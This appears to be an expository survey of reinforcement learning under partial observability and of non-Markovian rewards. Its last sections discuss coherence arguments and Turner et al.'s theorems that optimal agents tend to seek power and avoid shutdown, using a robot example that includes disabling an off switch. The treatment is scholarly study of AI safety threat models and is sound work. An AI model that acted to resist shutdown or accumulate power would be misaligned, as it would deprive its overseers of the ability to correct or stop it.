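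It follows that the beliefs themselves have the Markov property, and a POMDP becomes an MDP whose states are beliefs. Spaan credits this step to work by Stratonovich, Dynkin and Karl Johan Åström between 1960 and 1965. The Bellman equation holds again:

$$V^*(b) = \max_a \Big[ \sum_s b(s)\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o P(o \mid b, a)\, V^*(b^{a,o}) \Big],$$

where $b^{a,o}$ is the belief after action $a$ and observation $o$. The theorem of Derman and Strauch shows that memory gains nothing in an MDP, and here the corresponding result is that memory beyond the belief gains nothing.

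The agent in this new MDP doesn't earn reward just for believing that it is in a good state, although Kaelbling and colleagues note that it seems to. It can't choose its beliefs, because they follow from its actions and observations by Bayes' rule. The expected reward under the belief is the true expected reward if the model is correct, but with a wrong model the two can differ, and the agent may plan for rewards it won't receive.

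The conversion also makes the Bellman equation harder to solve. The corridor has four states, but its beliefs form a continuous three-dimensional space, so the equation now has infinitely many unknowns. Solving it requires some information about the shape of $V^*$.

### Listening before opening a door

A second example from Kaelbling and colleagues shows that shape, as well as an agent acting purely to gain information. An agent faces two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives −1 and identifies the tiger's side correctly 85 percent of the time. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

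Let $b$ be the probability that the tiger is on the left. If the agent has only one decision left, its options have the following expected rewards:

$$\text{open right: } 110b - 100, \qquad \text{open left: } 10 - 110b, \qquad \text{listen: } -1.$$

Each expected reward is a straight line in $b$, and the agent gets the highest of the three. The highest expected reward therefore stays at −1 between $b = 0.1$ and $b = 0.9$ and rises in a straight line to 10 at either end. When the agent knows nothing ($b = 0.5$), opening a door has an expected reward of −45.

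The same reasoning works for any finite number of steps. A plan for $t$ steps names a first action and then, for each possible observation, a plan for the remaining $t-1$ steps. In each hidden state $s$, a plan $\pi$ has some expected return $V_\pi(s)$. The agent doesn't know the state, so to it the plan is worth the average

$$V_\pi(b) = \sum_s b(s)\, V_\pi(s),$$

which is linear in $b$. There are finitely many plans, and the best value $V_t(b)$ is the maximum of their values. It is therefore made up of flat pieces (piecewise linear) and curves upward (convex). Richard Smallwood and Edward Sondik used this property in 1973 to find exact solutions for finite horizons.

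The convex shape means that information never has negative value to an agent that plans optimally. If a reliable informant could reveal the tiger's side without penalty before the last decision, the expected reward of an agent that knew nothing would rise from −1 to a guaranteed 10. Listening gives less reliable information about the tiger's side and carries a penalty of 1. It doesn't move the tiger, but it improves the agent's choice of door. A POMDP needs no special category for actions that gather information. Spaan mentions a similar choice in bridge maintenance, where an inspection can reveal damage but requires closing the bridge.

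In the discounted infinite-horizon problem, an agent that starts with no information about the tiger's position does best to listen until it has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other. Hearing it once raises the agent's belief that the tiger is on that side to 0.85, at which opening the opposite door still has an expected immediate reward of −6.5. A lead of two raises the belief to 0.97 and the expected reward to 6.7. Hearing left, right and left again produces the same belief as hearing left once, so both histories call for the same action.

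To run this policy, the agent needs only a small counter for the difference, not probabilities. The lead it needs depends on the sensor. If listening is right only 65 percent of the time, the agent needs a lead of five. In some POMDPs that never end, no finite amount of memory is enough for optimal behaviour.

### What exact planning costs

With three actions and two observations, the tiger problem has 27 two-step plans, about 2,200 three-step plans and more than 14 million four-step plans. Most of them are never best under any belief. Only five of the two-step plans are ever best, so a planner that builds on these five has to consider only $3 \times 5^2 = 75$ three-step plans. Kaelbling and colleagues' algorithm saves further work by searching for beliefs at which a new plan would beat all the plans found so far. Even so, experiments by 1998 suggested that it became impractical beyond about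 15 states and 15 observations.

Better algorithms can't fully remove the difficulty. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that finite-horizon planning is PSPACE-complete when the agent sees the state only partially. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but unlimited time, and researchers believe they are harder than NP-complete ones. When the state is visible, planning takes only polynomial time. Planning is also easier, though still NP-complete, for an agent that receives no observations, because it needs only one sequence of actions rather than a plan for every sequence of observations it might receive.

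Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that even if a designer could spend unlimited time on computation in advance, an agent most likely could not run an optimal policy with polynomial time and memory at each step.

When the horizon is infinite, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a POMDP has a policy that reaches a given target. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved this for both the discounted and undiscounted cases in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003).

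Discounting limits the practical effect of this result. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$. Everything after the first 100 steps then contributes at most $0.9^{100} \times 10$, or about 0.0003, to the return. A planner can ignore those later steps and still find the best achievable return to within that margin. It can't always decide whether the best return reaches a target that lies inside the margin, but few designers need to know that. The planner still has to plan for the first 100 steps, which is PSPACE-hard in general.

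In Loch and Singh's comparison, a memoryless policy reached the goal of an 89-state office more often than an agent that tracked beliefs. An optimal policy based on beliefs can't earn a lower expected return than a memoryless one, but planning for an office of that size was approximate, which may explain the result.

### When the agent must learn the model

The agent needs the transition and observation probabilities to apply Bayes' rule, and so far we have assumed it knows them. Learning them is a separate problem, which can be very hard even when planning is trivial.

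A lock has a six-digit code, and an agent enters one digit at each step. The lock stays in a good state while every digit is right, but one wrong digit puts it in a bad state for the rest of the episode. The two states look the same until the end, when the agent earns 1 if the lock opens. An agent that knows the code has nothing to plan, but one that doesn't has to try up to a million codes, because a failed attempt doesn't reveal which digit was wrong. If the agent could see the lock's state, it could find the digits one at a time in at most 60 attempts.

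*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs* (Jin, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) uses locks of this kind to prove a general lower bound. With $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, any algorithm needs on the order of $A^{H-1}$ episodes to reliably find a good policy in some POMDPs, even though they have just a handful of states and observations.

Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, also give a condition that rules these cases out. The matrix of observation probabilities, with one column for each state, must have a smallest singular value of at least some $\alpha > 0$. They call a POMDP that meets this condition weakly revealing, and explain that any two beliefs with no possible state in common must then predict different frequencies of observations.

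A POMDP can fail the condition even if each state has different observation frequencies. Suppose one state always shows heads, another always shows tails, and a third shows each half the time. An agent that is certain of the third state expects the same observations as one that considers the first two equally likely. Every POMDP with more states than possible observations fails the condition.

In weakly revealing POMDPs, the number of episodes needed to find a good policy grows only polynomially with the numbers of states, actions, observations and steps, and with $1/\alpha$. Liu and colleagues prove this for a simple algorithm. It keeps every model that fits the data almost as well as the best-fitting one. From these it picks the model whose best policy has the highest predicted return, and follows that policy. If the return is as high as predicted, the agent has found a good policy. If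 not, the new data make the model fit worse, and the algorithm eventually drops it.

The corridor has four states and two observations, so it fails the condition. But the robot can learn more by moving and looking again. A move east from cell 2 usually reveals the goal, as does a move west from cell 4, while neither move can reveal it from cell 1. Liu and colleagues extend the condition to such cases by applying it to the next $m$ observations together, and the corridor satisfies this version with $m = 2$. The number of episodes needed then grows with $A^m$, and they prove that some growth of this kind is unavoidable. In the lock, the agent must enter the whole code before it sees anything, so $m$ is as long as the episode and the condition doesn't help.

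These results bound how much experience an agent needs, but not how much computation. To find the most promising model and its best policy, the algorithm has to solve a planning problem that is intractable even for a single known model. Jin and colleagues avoid this with a second algorithm for the special case where an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state and every episode begins in the same state. This algorithm needs only polynomial time and data, provided that any two states differ enough in their observation frequencies. Researchers are still looking for weaker conditions, for example in *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (2026).

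### Summaries that don't name the hidden states

A belief is a list of probabilities for states the agent cannot observe. In 2001, Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed an alternative called the predictive state representation, which summarises the history as predictions about what the agent can observe. Each prediction is the probability that the agent would make certain observations if it took certain actions.

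In the corridor, two such predictions are enough whenever the goal isn't in sight: the probability $e$ of seeing it after a move east and the probability $w$ of seeing it after a move west. After two failed moves east, they are 0.22 and 0.68. They contain the same information as the belief, because

$$b(2) = \frac{0.9e - 0.1w}{0.8}, \qquad b(4) = \frac{0.9w - 0.1e}{0.8},$$

and cell 1 has whatever probability is left. In general, a POMDP with $n$ hidden states never needs more than $n$ predictions. An agent can check predictions against its own experience, which it can't do with probabilities of hidden cells. Jin and colleagues' learning algorithm exploits a closely related idea. It describes the environment by matrices that refer only to actions and observations, and multiplying them gives the probability of any sequence.

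Exact predictions can still be too expensive to store or to learn. Subramanian and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observed Systems*, ask how much an agent loses with an imperfect summary. Let $z$ be the summary of a history, and suppose that for every history and action two things hold. The expected reward predicted from $z$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, and the predicted probability of any set of next summaries is within $\delta$ of the truth. If the agent plans as if $z$ were the state of an MDP, its expected return falls short of the best possible by at most

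$$\frac{2(\varepsilon + \gamma \delta D)}{1 - \gamma},$$

where $D$ is the difference between the highest and lowest values that the agent computes for its summaries.

The bound comes from adding up errors. In each step, the agent misjudges the reward by at most $\varepsilon$. It also misjudges the value of what comes next by at most $\delta D$, because it assigns at most $\delta$ of the probability to the wrong summaries, and no two summaries differ in value by more than $D$. Over an infinite run, the discounted errors add up to at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the error per step. The bound includes a factor of 2 because the agent may both undervalue the best policy and overvalue its own.

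Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and both errors are 0.01. Then $D$ is at most 10, and the loss is at most 2 on a scale of 10. This is a weak guarantee for errors of 1 percent, although the actual loss may be much smaller. Nine-tenths of the bound comes from $\delta$, so in long tasks predicting the summary's own future accurately matters more than predicting the next reward. Majeed and Hutter's condition for merging histories is weaker, because it allows the histories to have different futures as long as their optimal values agree. But a designer would have to know those values to check the condition, whereas a designer can estimate $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ from data because they concern only rewards and summaries.

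### When the last few steps are enough

The simplest summary is a window of the last $L$ actions and observations. Sometimes it loses nothing, as in the pole-balancing task, where an agent can calculate the hidden velocities from a few recent positions. More often, older events still contain some information, and a window works if their influence fades.

Golowich and colleagues prove in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) that the error in an agent's starting guess fades when observations are informative enough. They require the observation frequencies predicted from any two beliefs to differ by at least a fixed fraction of the difference between the beliefs. Liu and colleagues show that this is nearly the same as being weakly revealing in a single step. Under this condition, an agent can start from a rough guess about the state $L$ steps ago, update it with Bayes'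 rule on the events since then, and arrive close to the true belief if $L$ is large enough.

A planner can then make a table with one entry for each possible window and work backwards from the last step, as in an MDP. It finds a nearly optimal policy in quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) relies on the same fading of old information, but for agents that have to learn the model.

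The corridor doesn't meet the condition, because three of its cells look the same, and a short window can fail badly there. Suppose the robot knows that it starts in cell 1, moves east twice and doesn't see the goal. It can't be in cell 4, because it would have had to pass the goal to get there. Its correct belief is 0.53 for cell 1 and 0.47 for cell 2, so it should keep going east, which gives it a 0.43 probability of reaching the goal on the next move. Suppose instead that it remembers only the two moves and what it saw after them, and assumes it was equally likely to have started them in any of the three ordinary cells. Its belief is then the one in the last row of the table, with a probability of 0.74 for cell 4. It therefore turns west, and its probability of reaching the goal on the next move drops to 0.05.

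## An errand with ordered steps: rewards that depend on the past

The robot in the corridor needed its history because it couldn't see where it was. Another robot always knows its position and earns a reward of 1 for bringing coffee to an office, but only if it went to the coffee machine first and broke no vase on the way. A reward based on position alone can't express this errand.

Suppose a robot must fetch coffee and take it to the office in a corridor of three cells. The coffee machine is in the west cell, the office is in the east cell, and the robot starts in the middle. It has to go west the first time it is in the middle cell and east the second time. If the reward depends only on the current cell and the move, the corridor is an ordinary MDP, so it has an optimal policy that always makes the same move in the middle cell. If that move is west, the robot never reaches the office, and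 if it is east, the robot arrives without coffee. Whatever the rewards are, one of these failures earns at least as much as the correct errand.

### A machine that tracks the errand

The missing information is small enough for a reward machine, an automaton that tracks progress and determines the reward. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed the idea in 2018, and Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, use nearly the same errand as their running example. The machine needs two working states:

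| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Reaches the coffee machine | Carrying coffee | 0 |
| No coffee | Breaks a vase | Failed (end) | 0 |
| Carrying coffee | Reaches the office | Delivered (end) | 1 |
| Carrying coffee | Breaks a vase | Failed (end) | 0 |

After any other event the machine stays where it is and the reward is 0. A labelling function $L$ lists the events that occur when action $a$ takes the robot from $s$ to $s'$. If the machine is in state $u$, its next state and the reward are

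$$u' = \delta_u\big(u, L(s,a,s')\big), \qquad r = \delta_r\big(u, L(s,a,s')\big).$$

The reward isn't Markovian in the position $s$ alone, but it is Markovian in the pair $(s,u)$. These pairs are the states of a new MDP, the product of the map and the machine. The robot's position changes with the same probabilities as before, and the event determines how the machine state changes.

Suppose the floor has 25 cells, including one coffee machine, one office and three vases. The product has $25 \times 2 = 50$ pairs in which the errand is still running, plus the two endings. Some of the 50 never occur, because the robot can't be at the coffee machine without coffee, in the office with undelivered coffee, or on a vase with the errand still running. That leaves 21 cells for each machine state, or 42 pairs, far fewer than the number of possible histories.

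Any standard algorithm can learn on the product, but Toro Icarte and colleagues found that an agent learns much faster if it can also read the machine's rules. Carrying coffee doesn't change how the robot moves around the floor, so the robot can learn about both machine states from each move. If it enters the office without coffee, it can work out that the same move would have earned 1 with coffee, and learn from that imagined experience too. With Q-learning, this method still converges to an optimal policy.

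In one test, a simulated running robot had to go back and forth between two points. When it learned from imagined experiences, it completed about nine laps per episode. An agent that learned on the product without them did no better than random after 30 million steps, even though it had the machine state as an input. A hierarchical method, which learns a separate policy for each step of the errand, completed about six laps. With this method, the robot runs at full speed to each point without preparing to turn round. On the coffee errand, the hierarchical agent goes to the nearest coffee machine even when using another would make the whole trip to the office shorter.

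### When the environment looks back too

Gaon and Brafman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, trace rewards of this kind to Fahiem Bacchus, Craig Boutilier and Adam Grove, who extended MDPs in 1996 to rewards that depend on the entire history. A function of all possible histories is too large to write down, so researchers used logical formulas to describe properties of a history and developed ways to add just enough information to the state to check those formulas.

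*Regular Decision Processes* (Brafman and De Giacomo, 2019) defines a model in which the next state, as well as the reward, may depend on any regular property of the history. A property is regular if an automaton with a fixed number of states can check it as events arrive. The paper's example is a drive from one place to another. If it has rained, then frozen, and the temperature hasn't risen above 2°C since, the car arrives undamaged with probability 0.8. If it has rained and stayed cold but never frozen in this way, the probability is 0.98. No fixed window of recent days is enough to distinguish these cases, because a cold spell can last longer than the window.

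The conversion to an MDP is the same as for the errand, with one automaton for each condition. In the worst case, an automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of its formula, but Brafman and De Giacomo note that it often stays small in practice. They also show that a regular decision process can approximate any POMDP as closely as desired, without assuming hidden states.

### Learning the automaton

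An agent that isn't given the automaton has to infer one from its runs. Two histories belong in the same automaton state if every continuation earns the same rewards after both. In the errand, a robot that has just collected coffee and one that has done nothing have both earned 0. But going to the office now earns 1 for the first and 0 for the second, so the automaton needs a separate state for each history.

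Gaon and Brafman combine ordinary reinforcement learning with L*, Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning an automaton by asking two kinds of question. The first is whether a particular history earns the reward, which the agent answers by trying to reproduce that history. The second is whether the current automaton is correct. To answer this, the agent searches its records for a run that the automaton misclassifies, and if it finds none, it keeps exploring until it does. Gaon and Brafman prove that the agent's policy converges to an optimal one if the reward is a regular function of history and the agent keeps trying every action.

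Convergence may take a very long time. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) notes that an exact sequence is hard to reproduce when actions have random effects. If each move succeeds with probability 0.9, a sequence of 20 moves succeeds 12 percent of the time, and one of 100 moves about once in 38,000 attempts. Gaon and Brafman's program stops after a fixed number of attempts and records the history as unrewarded. That record may be wrong, so their proof doesn't cover this shortcut. They also use a method that works only from recorded runs and merges histories that seem compatible, but one wrong merge early in the process can spoil the whole automaton.

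In *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (2023), Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues set the number of automaton states in advance and fit the transition probabilities to labelled runs. In one task, an agent pushes a box across a room, and the label records how much of a rug it dirtied (none, up to a quarter, or more). They trained on 75 runs and tested on 305. An automaton with four states predicted the right label 67 percent of the time, and one with eight states 91 percent. In a driving task with 300 training runs, accuracy rose from 67 to 93 percent.

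No finite automaton can count without limit. Brafman and De Giacomo give the example of a robot that earns a reward only if it has served exactly as many cups as people requested. If there are never more than ten open requests, eleven states are enough to count them, but without such a cap, no fixed number of states is enough. Standard reward machines also assign a fixed reward to each event, so they can't represent rewards that vary at random. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) proposes a version that can represent them.

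### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

The coffee errand needs a policy with memory. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, show that Markov rewards can fail to express even tasks that concern only memoryless policies. They consider three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. Either ranking may leave some pairs unranked. For each kind of task, they prove that there are some that no Markov reward can express.

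A simple version of one of their examples has two rooms, each with a red and a blue button. The agent alternates between the rooms whatever it presses. The designer accepts both policies that use a different button in each room, and rejects the two that use the same button in both. Let $V_{RB}$ be the expected return of pressing red in the first room and blue in the second, and so on. Each return is the sum of what the agent earns in the two rooms, so

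$$V_{RB} + V_{BR} = V_{RR} + V_{BB}.$$

If both accepted policies are optimal, the rejected ones must be optimal too, because otherwise the right-hand side would be smaller. Requiring only that each accepted policy beat each rejected one doesn't help, since the sums would still have to differ. The problem is solved if the reward can depend on the previous step, because the agent can then receive a reward of 1 whenever it presses a different colour from last time. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise finds that reward machines can produce this kind of ranking but Markov rewards cannot.

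Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that decides whether a suitable Markov reward exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it works in four steps:

1. List the policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
2. For each policy on either list, compute the expected discounted number of visits to each state and action. The policy's return is these numbers multiplied by the unknown rewards, so it is linear in the rewards.
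3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same return, and every other listed policy to fall short of it by at least $\varepsilon$.
4. Find the rewards that make $\varepsilon$ as large as possible. If $\varepsilon$ is positive, these rewards express the task. If not, no Markov reward does.

In the button example, adding the two requirements for the rejected policies gives $2\varepsilon \le 0$, so the algorithm reports that there is no solution. The last step is to solve a linear program, which takes polynomial time. The problem becomes NP-hard if the rewards must come from a fixed finite list.

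When Abel and colleagues ran this test on random sets of policies in small environments, they found some inexpressible sets in nearly every setting, and found more when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. But random sets may not resemble the tasks people want done. A designer who wants a single deterministic memoryless policy can make it optimal by giving a reward of 1 for each action it takes and 0 for every other action. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, acknowledge that defining a task by a single optimal policy makes the problem trivial. They instead require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because learning rarely finds the optimal policy in complex environments, and the better of two imperfect policies must still earn more reward.

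### Several goals, risk and patience

By this stricter standard, Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. This rules out ranking objectives in strict priority or maximizing whichever one is doing worst. Suppose one action always earns a point for Alice and another always earns a point for Bob. If the agent chooses Alice's action with probability $p$, the worse-off person gets $\min(p, 1-p)$ per step on average, which is highest at $p = 1/2$. Any single reward gives an average of the form $p\,r_A + (1-p)\,r_B$, which is a straight line in $p$, so it can't have its only peak in the middle.

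This result holds because, under any reward, even one that depends on the full history, a coin toss between "always Alice" and "always Bob" has an expected return equal to the average of the two policies' returns, while the fairness criterion ranks the coin toss above both. Skalse and Abate explain the result partly by memory, since the fair choice may depend on who has received more so far. But their criterion uses expected returns, and by Laroche and colleagues' theorem, a memoryless policy can match the expected returns of any history-dependent one. Memory would help if the designer wanted a fair split within each run.

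Memory matters more directly for risk. Many people would prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average, 5.5. Economists describe such preferences by applying a concave function, such as the square root, to the total. The certain 5 is then worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no second Markov reward can produce such a transformed return on every trajectory. This is because, if two Markov rewards rank all trajectories in the same way, their returns can differ only by a positive factor and a constant.

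Different time preferences cause trouble even for a plain sum. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, considers an agent that either works or plays at each step. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds up the two discounted returns:

| Plan | Total |
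|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But tomorrow it faces the same calculation and plays again, so it ends up with the worst plan in the table. Pitis proves that this conflict is general. When objectives may have different discount factors, no Markovian combination of them can simultaneously satisfy standard axioms of rational choice, remain indifferent whenever every objective is indifferent, and keep today's plans acceptable tomorrow.

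The fix is to multiply each objective's weight by its own discount factor after every step. On the second day, play counts for $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ and work for $0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$, so the agent works. The weights in this example depend only on how many steps have passed, so the agent needs only a step count, although Pitis describes it as having to remember that it has already played. When the discount factors vary with the state and action, the agent has to keep track of one extra number per objective.

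### Who supplies the larger state

These repairs support a general reply to the impossibility results, which is that the state was too small and a larger one makes the reward Markovian again. For risk, the agent can add its total so far to the state. If the episode has no discounting, the reward at each step is then the increase in the square root of that total. Going from 4 to 9 earns $3 - 2 = 1$, and over the episode these increases add up to the square root of the final total.

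The reply fails for fairness between expected returns, for the reason above. It also fails for rules about what an agent could do. Skalse and Abate give the example of an instruction to always be able to return to the start. In a known environment, a designer can penalize every state with no way back. But no single reward expresses the rule in every environment, and remembering the past doesn't help, because the rule concerns routes that the agent may never have taken.

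Even where a larger state would work, someone has to provide it. Toro Icarte and colleagues assign this to the programmer, who has to write the reward function anyway and can show its structure to the agent. Brafman and De Giacomo object that a robot's designer may have already fixed its state without knowing where the robot would work. Even if the designer can change the state, the Markovian version may be exponentially larger than a description of the rule. Without the larger state, the agent learns a poor compromise. In Gaon and Brafman's example, a robot should make coffee only on request but can't remember requests, so it may learn to make coffee always or never, depending on how often people ask and the cost of making it.

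An agent that learns the automaton does part of this work itself, but people still have to supply the events the automaton is built from. Srivastava and colleagues, for example, assume that a labelling function comes with the problem. If the robot can't detect a broken vase, an automaton built from the events it detects can't keep track of whether a vase has been broken.

### Safety rules and side effects

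Many safety rules have the form "never B after A". For example, a kitchen robot mustn't serve food after handling rubbish. If the state doesn't record whether the robot has handled rubbish, a reward that depends only on the current state and action can discourage serving food either every time or never. An automaton with three states can track the rule: A hasn't happened, A has happened, and the rule is broken. If washing makes it safe to serve again, the automaton also needs a transition from the second state back to the first.

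Tracking a rule doesn't make an agent obey it. In the coffee errand, breaking a vase only ends the run without a reward. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Toro Icarte and colleagues used in their office experiments, a careful route of 20 steps is worth $0.9^{19} = 0.135$, while a shortcut of 10 steps is worth $0.9^9 = 0.387$ if it succeeds. The shortcut is better if the risk of breaking a vase is below 65 percent. A large penalty for breaking a vase would change this calculation, but the designer would have to choose its size.

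Srivastava and colleagues avoid that choice by setting limits. Their agent plans on the product of the map and the learned automaton. It maximizes its reward for the main task, subject to caps on the expected frequency of each kind of side effect and on how much of the main task's return it may give up. They designed this for side effects that people discover only after deployment and that depend on a whole run. For example, a passenger may not mind if a self-driving car splashes through one puddle at speed, but may object if it keeps doing it.

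The researchers ran 10,000 simulations of each policy, with no allowance for side effects. In the box task, an agent that ignored side effects dirtied more than a quarter of the rug in 95 percent of runs. The new method found no plan when it could give up at most 15 percent of the main objective, but with a limit of 20 percent it found one that caused no side effects in any run. In the driving task, a limit of 15 percent was enough. An earlier method that treats side effects as Markovian caused them in at least 94 percent of runs on both tasks.

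This comparison overstates the benefit of memory. The earlier method did just as badly on side effects that depend on a single action, where memory isn't needed. Srivastava and colleagues attribute this to the way it divides the permitted loss among all states, which leaves too little in any one state for a precaution with a large loss, such as wrapping the box. The automaton is also only an approximation in the driving task, where a mild side effect means driving fast through puddles for more than a quarter of the route, because checking a proportion on routes of any length requires counting without limit. The planner could still succeed because, with no side effects allowed, it can stay well below the one-quarter threshold, which the automaton only approximates.

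## A robot that only twitches: preferences over whole histories

A reward machine tracks a few chosen events, such as a visit to the coffee machine, while a utility function over complete histories can depend on every observation and action. The function gives one number to each full sequence, and an agent maximizes it by choosing the policy with the highest expected utility. In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that maximizing such a function sets almost no limit on behaviour. In Fernandez's summary, the argument starts from the observation that any behaviour is optimal under some utility function. One of Shah's examples is a robot that only twitches.

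Suppose the robot follows a fixed programme of twitches, and call its policy $\pi$. For a complete history $H$, define

$$U(H) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } H \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ would take at that point,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The robot's own run always scores 1 and no run can score more, so twitching maximizes expected utility. The same construction works for any other deterministic policy.

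Shah's own version gives a point for each matching action, which works if the run never ends but can fail if it does. Suppose a twitch on the first step would snap the robot's power cable and end the run, while later twitches would be safe. Twitching immediately earns one point, but resting for one step and then twitching earns many, so a maximizer would rest first. Scoring the history as a whole removes the problem, because a single wrong action makes the score 0.

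If the robot makes the same twitch at every step, a simple reward for that twitch is enough to make its behaviour optimal, and a similar reward works for any memoryless policy. Utilities over histories extend this to policies with memory. In both cases, the utility depends on the actions themselves, not on their effects.

### When "utility maximizer" becomes a prediction

Shah was responding to coherence arguments. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. It will pay a penny for each swap to a fruit it prefers, and after three swaps it has its original fruit and three pence less. A very intelligent agent would presumably not let others exploit it, and the standard theorems then imply that it acts as if it maximized the expectation of some utility function. Some people concluded that such an agent would pursue goals in the world, and that a slightly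 wrong goal could be disastrous.

The conclusion doesn't follow if the utility function may depend on the whole history, because the agent may have wanted to make those three swaps. Grace (2021), writing for the research group AI Impacts, compares the claim that the agent was exploited to an airline boasting that it exploited a passenger by selling them a round trip. The passenger ends up back where they started with less money, but doesn't mind because they wanted to make the trip.

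We therefore can't predict what an agent will do just from knowing that it maximizes some utility function. Suppose the robot has twitched 100 times. One utility function gives 1 to histories in which it twitches forever, and another gives 1 to histories in which it twitches 100 times and then disables its off switch. Its behaviour so far is optimal under both. But the claim that the robot maximizes the number of boxes on a shelf at the end of the day is testable, because it is false if the robot twitches when it could be stacking boxes. Similarly, calling a process Markov rules nothing out until we specify a state that contains less than the full history.

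In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez accepts that every object maximizes some utility function, for example one that gives 1 to whatever the object actually causes and 0 to everything else. But he argues that if it is a good idea for someone to model an agent as a maximizer, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to that person. This is a reasonable test. An observer must already know the twitching robot's programme to write down its utility function, so the function adds nothing. But "it wants to win" describes a chess player briefly and helps an observer predict many moves. The test doesn't show which kind of agent people will build.

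### Why most goals seem to favour staying switched on

Many researchers expect capable agents to avoid shutdown whatever their goals are. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that a surviving agent has at least some power to pursue its goals and a dead one has none. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this into theorems about MDPs with rewards on states. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to earn reward from there, over a range of possible reward functions $R$:

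$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big].$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for where the agent already is, and the factor in front converts the total into an average per step.

A robot has two possible first moves. Action A leads to a junction with three buttons, each of which takes the robot to a different end state, where it stays. Action B shuts the robot down for good. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

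If only the end state matters, as it does when the agent maximizes its long-run average reward, the optimal action is the one that leads to the end state with the highest reward. The rewards of the four end states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so each is equally likely to be the highest. The robot can reach three of these states only through A, so A is optimal with probability 3/4.

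Turner and colleagues' argument does not rely on probabilities. Any four different rewards, say 10, 5, 3 and 0, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and 6 of these give shutdown the 10. In each of the 6, swapping shutdown's reward with that of any one of the other three end states produces an assignment that favours A, and these swaps produce all 18 remaining assignments. The theorems generalise this swap. If the states reachable after one action contain a relabelled copy of those reachable after another, and some further conditions hold, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the first action as favour the second.

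### The same robot with other utility functions

Now suppose the robot can still press one of the three buttons after shutdown. The history records which button it pressed, but nothing else changes. If the utility function is defined over full histories, there are six histories, three after A and three after B, so with independent random utilities A is optimal with probability 1/2. If the utility function is defined only over what the robot observes, the three histories after B count as one again, and the probability returns to 3/4.

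With one press, utilities over end states and utilities over observation histories give the same answer, but they differ in longer runs. Suppose the robot presses a button ten times. After A, each press brings up one of three screens, and the last screen stays on forever. After B, the screen stays blank.

| What the utility depends on | A optimal, one press | A optimal, ten presses |
|---|---|---|
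| End state only | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Everything observed | 3/4 | 59,049/59,050 |
| Everything observed and done | 1/2 | 1/2 |

After A, $3^{10} = 59,049$ screen sequences are available. Turner reached the same ordering in 2021, finding a strong tendency for utilities over observation histories, a moderate one for rewards on states and none for utilities that also depend on the actions. When utilities also depend on the actions, as in the last row, each possible next action has the same chance of being optimal, so a typical optimal agent looks like Shah's twitching robot.

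B switches the robot off in every row, so only the goals make the difference. In the last row, a robot may prefer being off after pressing the second dead button to being off after pressing the first. Few people would give a robot such a goal, which is a reason to pay more attention to the first two rows. But this is a judgement about likely goals, and it doesn't follow from the structure of the environment.

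### Which goals to count

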